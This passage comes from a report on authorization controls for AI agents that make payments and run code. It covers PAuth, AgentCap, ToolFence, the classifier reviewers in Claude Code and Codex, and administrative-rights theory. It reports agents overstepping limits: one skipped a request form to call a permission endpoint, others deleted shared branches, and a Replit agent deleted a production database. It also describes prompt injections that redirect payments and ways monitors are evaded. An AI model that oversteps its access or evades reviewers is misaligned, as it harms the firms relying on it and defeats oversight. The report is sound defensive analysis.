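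This argument works for a garbled account number but not for a missing condition. Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay invoice 4471 once the goods have arrived, and the translation leaves out the delivery condition. The slice would permit paying the right amount to the right payee before the goods arrive. An agent trying to finish the task could make that payment early even without an attacker.

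PAuth also assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully before signing, and that services report their own data truthfully. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a manipulated prompt may ask for a broader slice than the user intended. An envelope certifies only where a value came from. If a fraudster emails a false invoice, the mail service can truthfully certify that the email contains the fraudster's account number. If the firm wants the payee's account number to come from the supplier file instead, its request must make that clear.

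PAuth is meant to work alongside general limits, such as the firm's weekly limit, which Sharma and colleagues don't count as "authorization" in their narrow sense. They also exclude Progent, which they class as access control with policies written in advance, although Progent derives its first rules from the user's request. Clearer differences from Progent are that the service enforces PAuth's permissions and that a permission can be a formula over signed values. PAuth leaves preventing replay to the services, so Chase has to stop the agent from repeating an authorized payment in another session.

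### AgentCap

A firm can't make its bank adopt PAuth, but it can put stricter checks in its own gateway. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, issue a fresh token for each call. The agent proposes the call and declares an intent, such as "pay_bill". A policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

- AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent for suspicious conduct.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
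- Protected arguments, such as the payee, have an acceptable source.
- The policy allows the declared intent for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds valid tokens for any required earlier steps in the same session.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.

The token has an ID and lists the agent, session, action, resource and declared intent. It also records when the engine issued it, when it expires, how many calls it allows, the agent's trust score, the required earlier steps, the forbidden combinations and a reference to the log entry for the decision. The engine signs the token, and a separate gateway verifies it before forwarding the call. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and can be used once.

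The declared intent, like a declared purpose, gives little protection against a hijacked agent, but the check on arguments gives more. The policy labels sources as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, for example, while free text from a tool usually isn't. AgentCap blocks a payment if the payee appears only in untrusted text. If a transaction record contains hidden instructions to pay an attacker, the payment fails, but the agent can still pay someone the user named, even if that name also appears in the record.

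The sample payment rule protects the choice of payee but not the amount, so by itself it would let hidden text raise a payment to supplier S from €1,840 to €18,400.

The trust score may also stop legitimate work. By default, an agent starts at 0.8, and each refused call multiplies its score by 0.7. The sample rule requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so a single refusal would lower a new agent's score to 0.56 and stop all its payments. Each normal call then closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. Getting back to 0.8 would take 79 normal calls:

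$$1 - 0.44 \times 0.99^{79} \approx 0.801$$

An attacker who can't redirect a payment might therefore still block payments by provoking one refusal. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings for the score, and the legitimate request went through in each trial, but the trials don't show what would happen over a working day with a few mistaken refusals.

They tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases in which a tool's reply contains instructions to do direct harm or send out private data:

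| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in completion of clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

AgentDojo has 97 clean tasks, meaning tasks without an attack, so the drops of 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points amount to three and seven tasks. Each figure comes from one run. A repeat could easily change the three-task loss, but it is very unlikely to substantially change the drop in successful attacks from 45% to 5%.

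Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to influence the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, or supplied a protected value through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, which had the same gaps. Its zeros therefore depend partly on the model itself and don't show that the policies were complete.

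Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on the same 949 attacked AgentDojo cases. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of clean tasks and 59.64% of tasks under attack. AgentCap completed 78.35% and 74.88%, and let fewer attacks succeed. They found that Progent's rules often limited arguments to values the model had predicted, and so blocked legitimate calls.

The comparison gives AgentCap one advantage, because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, while Progent had to generate its rules as each task ran. They froze the policies before the tests and included no rules against particular attack texts, but they knew what kinds of task to expect, which a firm knows only for routine work. AgentCap also derives less from the request than Progent or PAuth does, using it mainly as a trusted source for arguments.

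AgentCap can find some mistakes in hand-written policies before anyone uses them. Its analyser found that one sample policy would never allow an agent to delete a customer, because a required earlier step conflicted with a forbidden combination. It can't detect when somebody has labelled the wrong source as trusted.

### ToolFence

ToolFence, the system by Li and colleagues, lets the request determine which source each argument may come from. Before the agent sees any outside text, a language model assigns every argument one of three bindings:

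| Binding | What the fixed check requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | The exact value from the user's request or a trusted record | The user states an amount of $100 |
| Derived | A value from a named field of a named tool's output in this session | The payee in a bill file that the user specified |
| Free | Nothing | The wording of a payment note |

If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the payee named in a particular bill file, the payee must come from that file. The agent can read an email that contains a different account number, but it can't pay that account. This is more exact than dividing sources into trusted and untrusted, because the file counts as a source for this payment only. But if an attacker can edit the bill file, the agent is allowed to pay the attacker's account. TraceGrant failed in the same way when an attacker changed the account number in a bill.

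ToolFence also limits how often and at what stage the agent may use a permission, and it reserves each use before the call. If the agent needs a permission that the first translation left out, a separate language model can add it. The fixed check still applies.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 21.2% to 0%, and the share of clean tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. No attack succeeded with any of the three other models either. Runs took on average 1.63 times as long as without a defence, a much smaller delay than CaMeL's.

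Li and colleagues then removed parts of ToolFence to see what each contributed, using the model Llama3.3-70B on Agent Security Bench. Without the bindings on arguments, successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the later additions to permissions, successful attacks stayed about as rare, but the agent completed only 35.8% of tasks under attack instead of 44.3%. This was worse than with no defence (40.1%), so the first translation must have left out many permissions that the tasks needed.

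ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks unfold over many steps. Between 20.1% and 38.3% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 76.3% to 82.1% without a defence. These attacks spread false information over several search results, emails and calendar entries until the harmful action looks like a normal part of the task. The model that reviews missing permissions may then approve too many of them.

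In another test, the complete set of checks let through five of 285 unauthorized requests. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence had to accept the account because it came from the user. Something similar could happen at the firm if a fraudster sends the finance manager a new account number and she copies it into her request.

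### Instructions that change midway

The finance manager may also change her instructions after the agent has started. If the software keeps the old permissions, it might carry out the old instruction, but if it discards them all, it has to ask her again about things she didn't change. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to update only the affected permissions.

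One system stores permissions as a graph with three kinds of node: what the user has approved, facts from reliable sources, and values computed from these. Arrows show what each value depends on. Suppose a user is booking flights for passengers A and B, with a limit of $100 each, and then changes B's date. The flight already selected for B depends on the old date, so its permission lapses, while everything for A remains valid. If the new flight costs $120, the system asks the user to raise B's limit without reopening A's booking.

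The system asks for separate approval of some consequences. For example, if a user pays a $348 fare with a nonrefundable $500 certificate, they lose the remaining $152, and approving the fare doesn't mean they accept that loss. If one missing fact would let the system compute two other missing values, it asks only for that fact. It blocks an action without asking when the action breaks a business rule that the user can't waive.

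Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, 492 runs in all. Agents made an unsafe change in 75 runs with only a written policy in the prompt, in 45 with Progent and in 8 with the graph. The graph matched or improved the task completion rate in five of the six combinations of model and task type. Progent reduced it by 17.5 to 24.5 points on the retail tasks. This supports Suresh and Gao's finding that Progent blocks legitimate calls, although competitors ran both tests.

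A language model played the users, so the tests don't show whether real people would answer the questions sensibly. Developers wrote the rules for every tool and its consequences. Two GPT-5.6 Sol reviewers judged which changes were unsafe, and a person settled their disagreements, so a mistake both reviewers made would have gone unnoticed. In the eight remaining cases, either the developers' rules missed something or the reviewers were wrong.

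### What the benchmark scores can support

It would be tempting to rank these systems by their scores on AgentDojo. But the undefended agents in these studies differ more than the defended ones:

| System | Successful attacks without the defence | With it | Who wrote the permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% | 1.0% | A language model, for each task |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | The researchers, for each type of work |
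| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | The researchers, for each type of work |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | A language model, for each task |

TraceGrant's tests started from only 9.64%. The studies used different models, attacks and selections of cases, so the gap between 0% and 1.0% is weak evidence of which system is safer. They also share a benchmark, so they have the same gaps in coverage. If AgentDojo rarely tests a changed amount, for example, every system here could fail to check amounts and still score well.

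The attacks on AgentCap and ToolFence were also fixed in advance. Other software had refined AgentLAB's attacks step by step, but even these targeted a different model and did not change when ToolFence blocked them. A real attacker could learn which arguments the policy leaves unprotected or which fields it trusts, and write to those. They could also try to get the false account number into the user's request. The zeros are good evidence that the defences stop common attacks not tailored to them, but they don't measure the probability that a determined thief will fail.

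Ambiguous requests can cause problems even without an attacker. Suppose the finance manager tells the agent to "pay what we owe supplier S". S has sent invoice 4471 for €1,840, a credit note for €300, and another invoice not due until next month. The translation could reasonably produce €1,840, €1,540 or a larger sum, and the fixed check would then enforce that amount exactly.

Sharma and colleagues expect agents to resolve such gaps before submitting a task. The agent would look up the missing values and highlight them in the text, and the user would confirm the new version. But by then the agent has read material that an attacker may have changed. A hijacked agent could insert the wrong account, and the finance manager would have to notice the error before confirming.

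A firm can limit the damage by requiring each call to satisfy both the permissions derived from the task and its standing rules:

$$P_{\text{call}} = P_{\text{task}} \cap P_{\text{standing}}$$

If the standing rules allow payments only to accounts in the supplier file, an agent that misreads the request may pay a supplier €300 too much, but it can't send the money to an account outside the file.

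## Letting a model judge each action

Standing rules can limit the firm's payments to suppliers on file, but they can't determine whether an action is what someone intended. Anthropic describes a user who told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule against deleting shared branches would prevent this, but it would also block the deletion when a user wanted it.

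Alternatively, a second model can read the request and the proposed action just before the action runs, then allow the action, block it or refer it to a person. This model makes the decision itself, whereas Progent and ToolFence use a model only to write permissions that a fixed program then applies.

Many of the rules people want seem to need judgement. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written for Claude Code in ordinary language. The product's built-in controls could express an estimated 16.6% of them according to an automatic classifier, and human annotators' labels suggested a lower figure. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect.

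### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview for people who might otherwise turn off permission checks. In August 2026 it became the default on several plans. According to the edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) checked on 12 November, interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Scripted runs and a configuration for US health data still start in manual mode.

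A proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules apply first. A built-in list passes tools that only read, and users can add rules of their own. Auto mode ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project pass without review, because version control lets the user inspect them later.
3. A classifier, itself a language model, examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of sub-agents. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking.
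4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but nothing else the agent wrote or read. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and removes tool results because they can contain injected text. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. A classifier with the same limited input couldn't tell whether the account number for invoice 4471 came from the supplier file or the PDF.

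More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as leaking data, disabling logs, using credentials the agent found, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it, and it doesn't treat a question like "can we fix this?" as an order. In August, Anthropic added a category of actions that the classifier should block even when the user asks for them, including sending secrets externally.

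Auto mode also reviews each handover to a sub-agent. Once the sub-agent is running, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task that no user wanted would look authorized.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, which limits its access to files and the network. With *Auto-review*, a second agent decides on requests to go beyond those limits instead of a person. OpenAI has this reviewer weigh the user's intent, the context, the security policy and the likely impact. The reviewer has no task of its own to finish, so it doesn't have to trade off persistence against restraint, which GPT-6.1 Astra had difficulty balancing.

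Codex's reviewer therefore judges far fewer kinds of action than Claude Code's. A command that stays inside the sandbox runs without review, even if it deletes the user's work there. Meta's Sentinel also reviews actions at a boundary, since it has to approve whatever Muse sends online.

### Anthropic's error rates

A reviewer can make two mistakes. It can miss an improper action, or it can block a proper one. In March Anthropic published rates for both:

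| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Wrong blocks | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Misses | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | Misses | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for ordinary work and the least certain. It amounts to about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick answer alone missed 6.6% of these actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the real calls. The second look removes most of those wrong blocks but lets more dangerous actions through.

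In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, which is a judgement that rules can't make. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier would accept this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

Anthropic's later tests gave better results. In the study where paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them. However, those commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, and most overeager actions are not clearly dangerous. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

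Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, some of which Anthropic never saw. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings.

In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, which would average less than one success in 720 attempts. Codex's Auto-review had a clearer effect, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a security researcher later got past auto mode in most of a handful of attempts.

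### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running software systems. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the improper ones. Over a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the improper actions and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the proper ones.

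Ji and colleagues consider this consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because their requests were much harder than ordinary work. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The missed file edits are a gap in coverage that a better classifier wouldn't close.

A command's text may also not show what the command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroyed something, and paired each with a task that had the same command but a safe tool. Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked a needed command in 3.9% of the safe ones. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the result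 is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic ships.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

When the reviewer only predicted a command's effects, it prevented about as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Running the command and observing its effects reduced this to 1.0% in Caper's own test set-up. However, the method only works for actions that software can rehearse and undo, so it can't be used for a bank transfer. Wu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper.

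Some reviewers are also poor at telling whether a permission is valid. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the operation the same and changed only the evidence of permission, for example by revoking a delegation. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly, but another, a filter designed to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

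A second test used 1,215 requests from public examples of Cedar and OpenFGA policies. The best model judged 99.1% of them correctly, but its answers were graded against those of the policy engines, so a firm that has written such a policy gains nothing by asking a model to interpret it.

Counting blocked operations can also make a reviewer look more careful than it is. With one answer format, a small model gave no usable decision in at least 117 of 160 cases. The software blocked all of those operations, although the model hadn't judged them.

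### Predicting what the user would decide

A reviewer could instead predict what a particular user would choose. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each item of data, such as a passport number, participants could tell the assistant to share it always, only this time, not this time, or never. A language model then predicted their choices from their earlier answers, some facts about them, and the choices of people with similar preferences.

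The researchers tested the model on 7,563 "always" or "never" decisions from 181 participants. It was right 85.1% of the time, while a program that always shared data would have been right 69% of the time. The model wrongly shared data in 15.2% of the cases where people wanted to withhold it, and wrongly withheld data in 14.8% of the cases where they wanted to share it. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for high-confidence predictions, but these covered only about 26% of requests, so the user would have to decide the rest.

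Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers and rose to 77.7% with answers from one to four queries. It was lowest for people whose choices varied between subjects, and for one such participant the model was right only 49% of the time. The test also left out the "only this time" answers, which may be the hardest to predict.

Even a perfect prediction of what a user would allow may be a poor authorization decision, because the user may be mistaken. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed the data it asked for, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that learns from those answers will overshare too. Wu and colleagues studied hypothetical data sharing, so their results don't show whether anyone could predict a finance manager's decisions about payments.

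### Errors over 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes $N$ actions, of which a share $q$ is improper. If the reviewer misses a share $m$ of the improper actions and blocks a share $f$ of the proper ones, the expected numbers of errors are:

$$\text{misses} = N q m, \qquad \text{wrong blocks} = N(1-q)f$$

With Anthropic's figures of $m = 0.17$ and $f = 0.004$, 1,000 actions give:

| Improper actions | Expected misses | Expected wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
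|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 68% |
| 100 | 17 | 3.6 | 96% |

How often a reviewer's blocks are correct depends on how often the agent misbehaves. If one action in 1,000 is improper, most blocks are mistakes, and users may learn to override them. If 100 are improper, nearly every block is correct, but the reviewer lets 17 improper actions through. At the error rates Ji and colleagues found for actions that reached the classifier, it would miss seven of ten improper actions in 1,000 and wrongly block 316 proper ones.

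A firm can't find its row in the table by counting blocks. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 entirely proper actions has the same 10% chance of at least one block:

$$1 - 0.996^{26} \approx 0.10$$

To estimate its misses, a firm has to examine a sample of the actions that passed.

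The averages also apply only if nobody is choosing actions to get past the reviewer. If a hijacked agent made three different attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 43% chance that at least one passed. The reviewer's decisions on similar attempts are probably related, which would lower this figure, but an attacker who knew the reviewer's weak points could raise it.

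### A model inside fixed rules

A fixed rule fails in cases its author didn't foresee. AgentCap's sample rule, for example, protected the payee but not the amount. A fixed rule fails the same way every time, so once somebody finds the gap, the firm can close it and test the correction. A model might flag €18,400 as unusual without any rule about amounts. But it might also approve the same payment in a slightly different context, and the firm can't list in advance which payments the model will approve.

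Text can also mislead a model. Keeping untrusted text away from the reviewer reduces this danger but also removes facts the reviewer may need. Trusted software can supply some of those facts. Auto mode, for instance, now checks whether code is going to a public or a private repository. A payments reviewer could receive S's account number directly from the supplier file.

The safest arrangement lets the model refuse actions that the rules allow, but never allow actions that the rules refuse:

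$$\text{permit} = \text{rules permit} \land \text{model passes}$$

If the rules allow payments of up to €5,000 to existing suppliers and the reviewer can only block payments, a deceived reviewer can let through a wrong payment to one of those suppliers, but the firm is no worse off than with the rules alone. A reviewer that can also grant exceptions could be deceived into approving a payment to anyone.

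Neither coding product limits its reviewer this way. Claude Code's classifier can approve a shell command that no "allow" rule covers, and Codex's reviewer can allow an action to run outside the sandbox. This is because developers can't list every command an agent will need, and rules broad enough to cover them all would restrict very little. Payments are different because the firm already knows its suppliers and can cap the amount.

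A reviewer that can only refuse can still do harm by blocking legitimate requests. When Jing and colleagues placed a second reviewer after their best one, it prevented one wrong approval and blocked 171 legitimate requests. The firm can block fewer legitimate payments by sending doubtful ones to the finance manager instead of denying them. If Anthropic's rates carried over to payments, which nobody has shown, and 1% of the accounts agent's 2,000 monthly calls were improper, she would have about 25 calls to check each month. The reviewer would still let through three or four improper calls without her seeing them, and only the fixed rules could stop those.

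## Administrative access: the right to change permissions

Fixed rules can stop an improper payment only if the agent can't change them. If the accounts agent can raise its own €5,000 ceiling or add an account to the supplier file, it can turn a forbidden payment into a permitted one and send it through the gateway.

An *administrative right* is the power to create, widen or withdraw permissions, as distinct from the power to use them. The firm's security officer may be able to let the accounts agent pay suppliers without being able to pay them herself, and the agent may be unable to give other agents the same permission. Mistakes with administrative rights tend to do more damage than mistakes in using a permission. A wrong payment to supplier S loses the firm €1,840, while a wrong grant allows every payment it covers until somebody notices and withdraws it.

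Software doesn't always label administrative operations as such. A useful test is whether, after the operation, somebody can make a call they couldn't make before, or can no longer make one they could. Using up a limit doesn't count. For four common operations, the answer depends on the details:

| Operation | Administrative if | Not administrative if |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting a password | The agent resets the finance manager's password and can read the email with the new one | The new password reaches only her |
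| Editing a configuration file that the agent reads | The file sets limits, tools or blocked commands | The file sets the wording of payment notes |
| Creating a second agent | The new agent gets wider permissions or its own weekly limit | The new agent has a narrower grant and shares the old limit |
| Assigning a role | The role carries any permission | The role is only a label, such as a place on a mailing list |

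Configuration files are the hardest to classify. Suppose an agent's configuration file contains an instruction to confirm delivery before paying. If the gateway also checks delivery, deleting the instruction changes the agent's behaviour but not its permissions. If nothing else checks delivery, the instruction is the firm's only control, and an agent that can edit the file can remove that control.

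### Two documented cases

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing a company assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried the permission endpoint, the interface that changes who has access. Nobody had told it to do this, and no attacker was involved. Vuppala doesn't report whether the call succeeded.

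The assistant's job was to file requests, so it didn't need write access to that endpoint. Vuppala recommends giving the agent a connection that can only check access. A separate provisioning service holds the credential for changing access, which the agent never receives. The service takes the account, the dashboard and the access level from the approved request instead of from the agent. It also checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

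Some firms instead let the agent use a shared administrator account, which is quicker to set up but leaves no record of who wanted or approved a change. Vuppala suggests testing the agent before release by giving it a genuine user and an urgent deadline, letting it try to grant access directly, and confirming that the user's permissions stay the same.

The other case concerns a party that answers an agent's permission prompts. Claude Code lets plugins, approval services and phone apps do this in the user's place. An answer is not supposed to override the user's prohibitions, but it can include changes to the permission rules, which is how "always allow" applies to later requests. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, found that the software checked changes that added permissions but not changes that removed prohibitions. In their demonstration, a remote service's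 reply approved an unrelated command and also removed the rule protecting a project's secrets. The agent could then read the secrets in that session and the next. The vendor's strict sandbox didn't prevent this, because it takes its limits from the same rules.

Each decision followed the rules in force at the time, so reviewing decisions individually would have found nothing wrong. The software also didn't record who wrote each rule, so the removal looked like the user's own edit.

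Five of 70 tools that relay prompts, including Anthropic's Remote Control, passed on rule changes written at the remote end. But only two of 2,227 plugins sent any rule changes, so blocking the dangerous changes would disrupt little. None of these replies could change the rules in a separate tier that a company administrator controls.

Fei and colleagues also worked out which changes such software can safely accept. If $M(R)$ is the set of actions that the rules $R$ deny, and the software doesn't know who wrote each rule, a change to $R'$ is safe only if

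$$M(R) \subseteq M(R')$$

Everything denied before a permission change must still be denied after it. Software that records who added each restriction can instead let each party remove only those it added. The researchers proved that neither limit can be loosened safely. Using their analysis, they correctly predicted whether the user's restrictions would survive in thirteen permission designs from ten agent systems. For four of the systems, they wrote down the predictions before running the software.

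If the finance manager approves invoice 4471 from her phone, her reply should therefore permit that payment and change nothing else.

The Replit agent that deleted a production database in 2025 also had access it didn't need, but that access let it change data rather than permissions. Removing the access would have prevented the deletion, but it would not have stopped an agent that could restore its own access.

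### Whether a right can spread

The firm might hope to check in advance that no series of permission changes will ever let the accounts agent edit suppliers, but each change may look harmless on its own. Suppose the purchasing manager can make anyone on the onboarding team a supplier editor, any team leader can add members, and the agent can create a team and lead it. If team leaders can also merge their teams, the agent may be able to join the onboarding team without anyone having intended it, and the purchasing manager could then make it a supplier editor.

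Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system. They start from the access matrix and add commands that change it. A command tests whether certain rights are present, and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys identities and resources. This one lets the owner of a file share it:

```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
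  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that didn't already contain it. Leaks are often intended, as when an owner shares a file. To get a useful answer, the firm first removes the people it trusts, such as the security officer, from the matrix and then checks whether everyone else could spread the right.

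The proof shows that the matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes an identity, and each identity owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the identity holds over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which only the identity at the machine's present position holds.
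4. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command that tests for these rights and replaces them. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new identity.
5. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state.

An algorithm that could detect leaks in every system could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. Harrison and colleagues add that for at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix.

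The result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. Some restrictions also make the question decidable:

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm always decide? | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | |
| Commands can't delete or destroy anything | No | |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes | Fast for any given set of commands, but probably slow if the commands can vary |
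| Commands can't create anything | Yes | Probably exponential time in the worst case |
| The system of Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) | Yes | Time proportional to the size of the system |

The second row comes from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo, listed in Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The last row comes from O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*. Allowing only one change per command is too strict for real systems, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

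The 1976 paper contains some errors. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, point out that the proof for one-change commands ignored deletions. Deletions matter because, under the 1976 paper's definition, a right that somebody loses and regains has leaked. They repaired the proof and showed that the general question remains undecidable under a more natural definition, in which a right leaks only when it appears where it didn't exist at the start.

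The most practical restriction for the firm is to prevent the accounts agent from creating agents, teams or roles. The firm can then analyse a fixed and fairly small matrix, and repeat the analysis whenever a person adds something to it. The analysis is slow in the worst case, but a firm with a few dozen identities and simple commands may never encounter it.

### Administrative roles and grant ceilings

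It also helps to limit what each administrator can do. Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999), in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, keep administrative roles apart from the ordinary roles that people use for their work. In the older model that ARBAC97 builds on, a user who holds a role can be a person or an autonomous agent. ARBAC97's central rule for assigning roles to users has three parts:

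$$\text{can\_assign}(\text{administrative role},\ \text{condition},\ \text{roles})$$

An administrator with the first may give any of the listed roles to a user who meets the condition. In the paper's example, a project security officer can make members of the engineering department into engineers on the project, but can't make anyone the project's leader, and can't bring in people from outside the department. The firm could write:

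| Administrative role | Condition on the user | Roles it may assign |
|---|---|---|
| Payments administrator | Works in finance and can't edit suppliers | Invoice reader, payables clerk |
| Supplier administrator | Works in purchasing and can't pay | Supplier editor |
| Chief security officer | Is an employee | The two administrative roles above |

The last column is a *grant ceiling*, the most that an administrator may give. The payments administrator can make the accounts agent a payables clerk without having that role. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, normally lets administrators grant only permissions they already hold. That stops an administrator from creating a role more powerful than their own, but anyone who grants payment rights must then be able to make payments too. A firm that wants to keep those two powers separate needs a separate list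 of the permissions each administrator may grant.

Because separate weekly limits add up, the firm also needs a ceiling on the total that an administrator may grant.

ARBAC97 checks its conditions only when an administrator assigns a role, as Sandhu and colleagues intended. If the payments administrator makes somebody a clerk, and a more senior administrator later makes the same person a supplier editor, the first assignment stands even though its condition no longer holds. The firm therefore also needs a standing constraint that refuses any change that would leave the same identity with both roles. The model allows such constraints.

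### Separation of duty

The reason for keeping those two roles apart is older than computers. A bookkeeper who can both add a supplier and pay it can invent a company and send it the firm's money. *Separation of duty* divides such a task so that fraud requires at least two people. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark and David Wilson, made this a central principle of commercial computer security. It gives the example of a purchase with separate steps for authorizing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorizing the payment.

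Clark and Wilson applied the principle to administration too. Whoever certifies a program and decides who may run it must not be able to run it. At the firm, this rule would bar the payments administrator from paying suppliers.

A system can separate duties sensibly without following Clark and Wilson's rules. Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and judged its separation of duty sensible, even though it didn't meet those rules. They also discuss *dynamic* separation, which depends on who has done what. One clerk might enter some payments and approve others, but never do both for the same payment. A small firm may prefer this approach because it requires fewer people.

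Separating duties works less well when agents hold both roles. Suppose one agent enters a payment, a second approves it, and each would accept a forged invoice 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept it 1% of the time. But if they run on the same model and read the same PDF, text that deceives one will probably deceive the other, and the rate could be close to 10%. A person should do the second check, or a fixed program should compare the payment with records neither agent can edit.

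### Rules for the accounts agent

The accounts agent needs to read several records that affect its own permissions, but it has no reason to change them:

| Record | What the agent may do | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Its limits | See how much remains | The payments administrator, with a second person's approval |
| Its activity log | Add entries | Nobody may alter or delete past entries |
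| The supplier list | Read it and request a correction | A supplier editor who can't pay |
| Its tools and configuration | Read them | The security officer |

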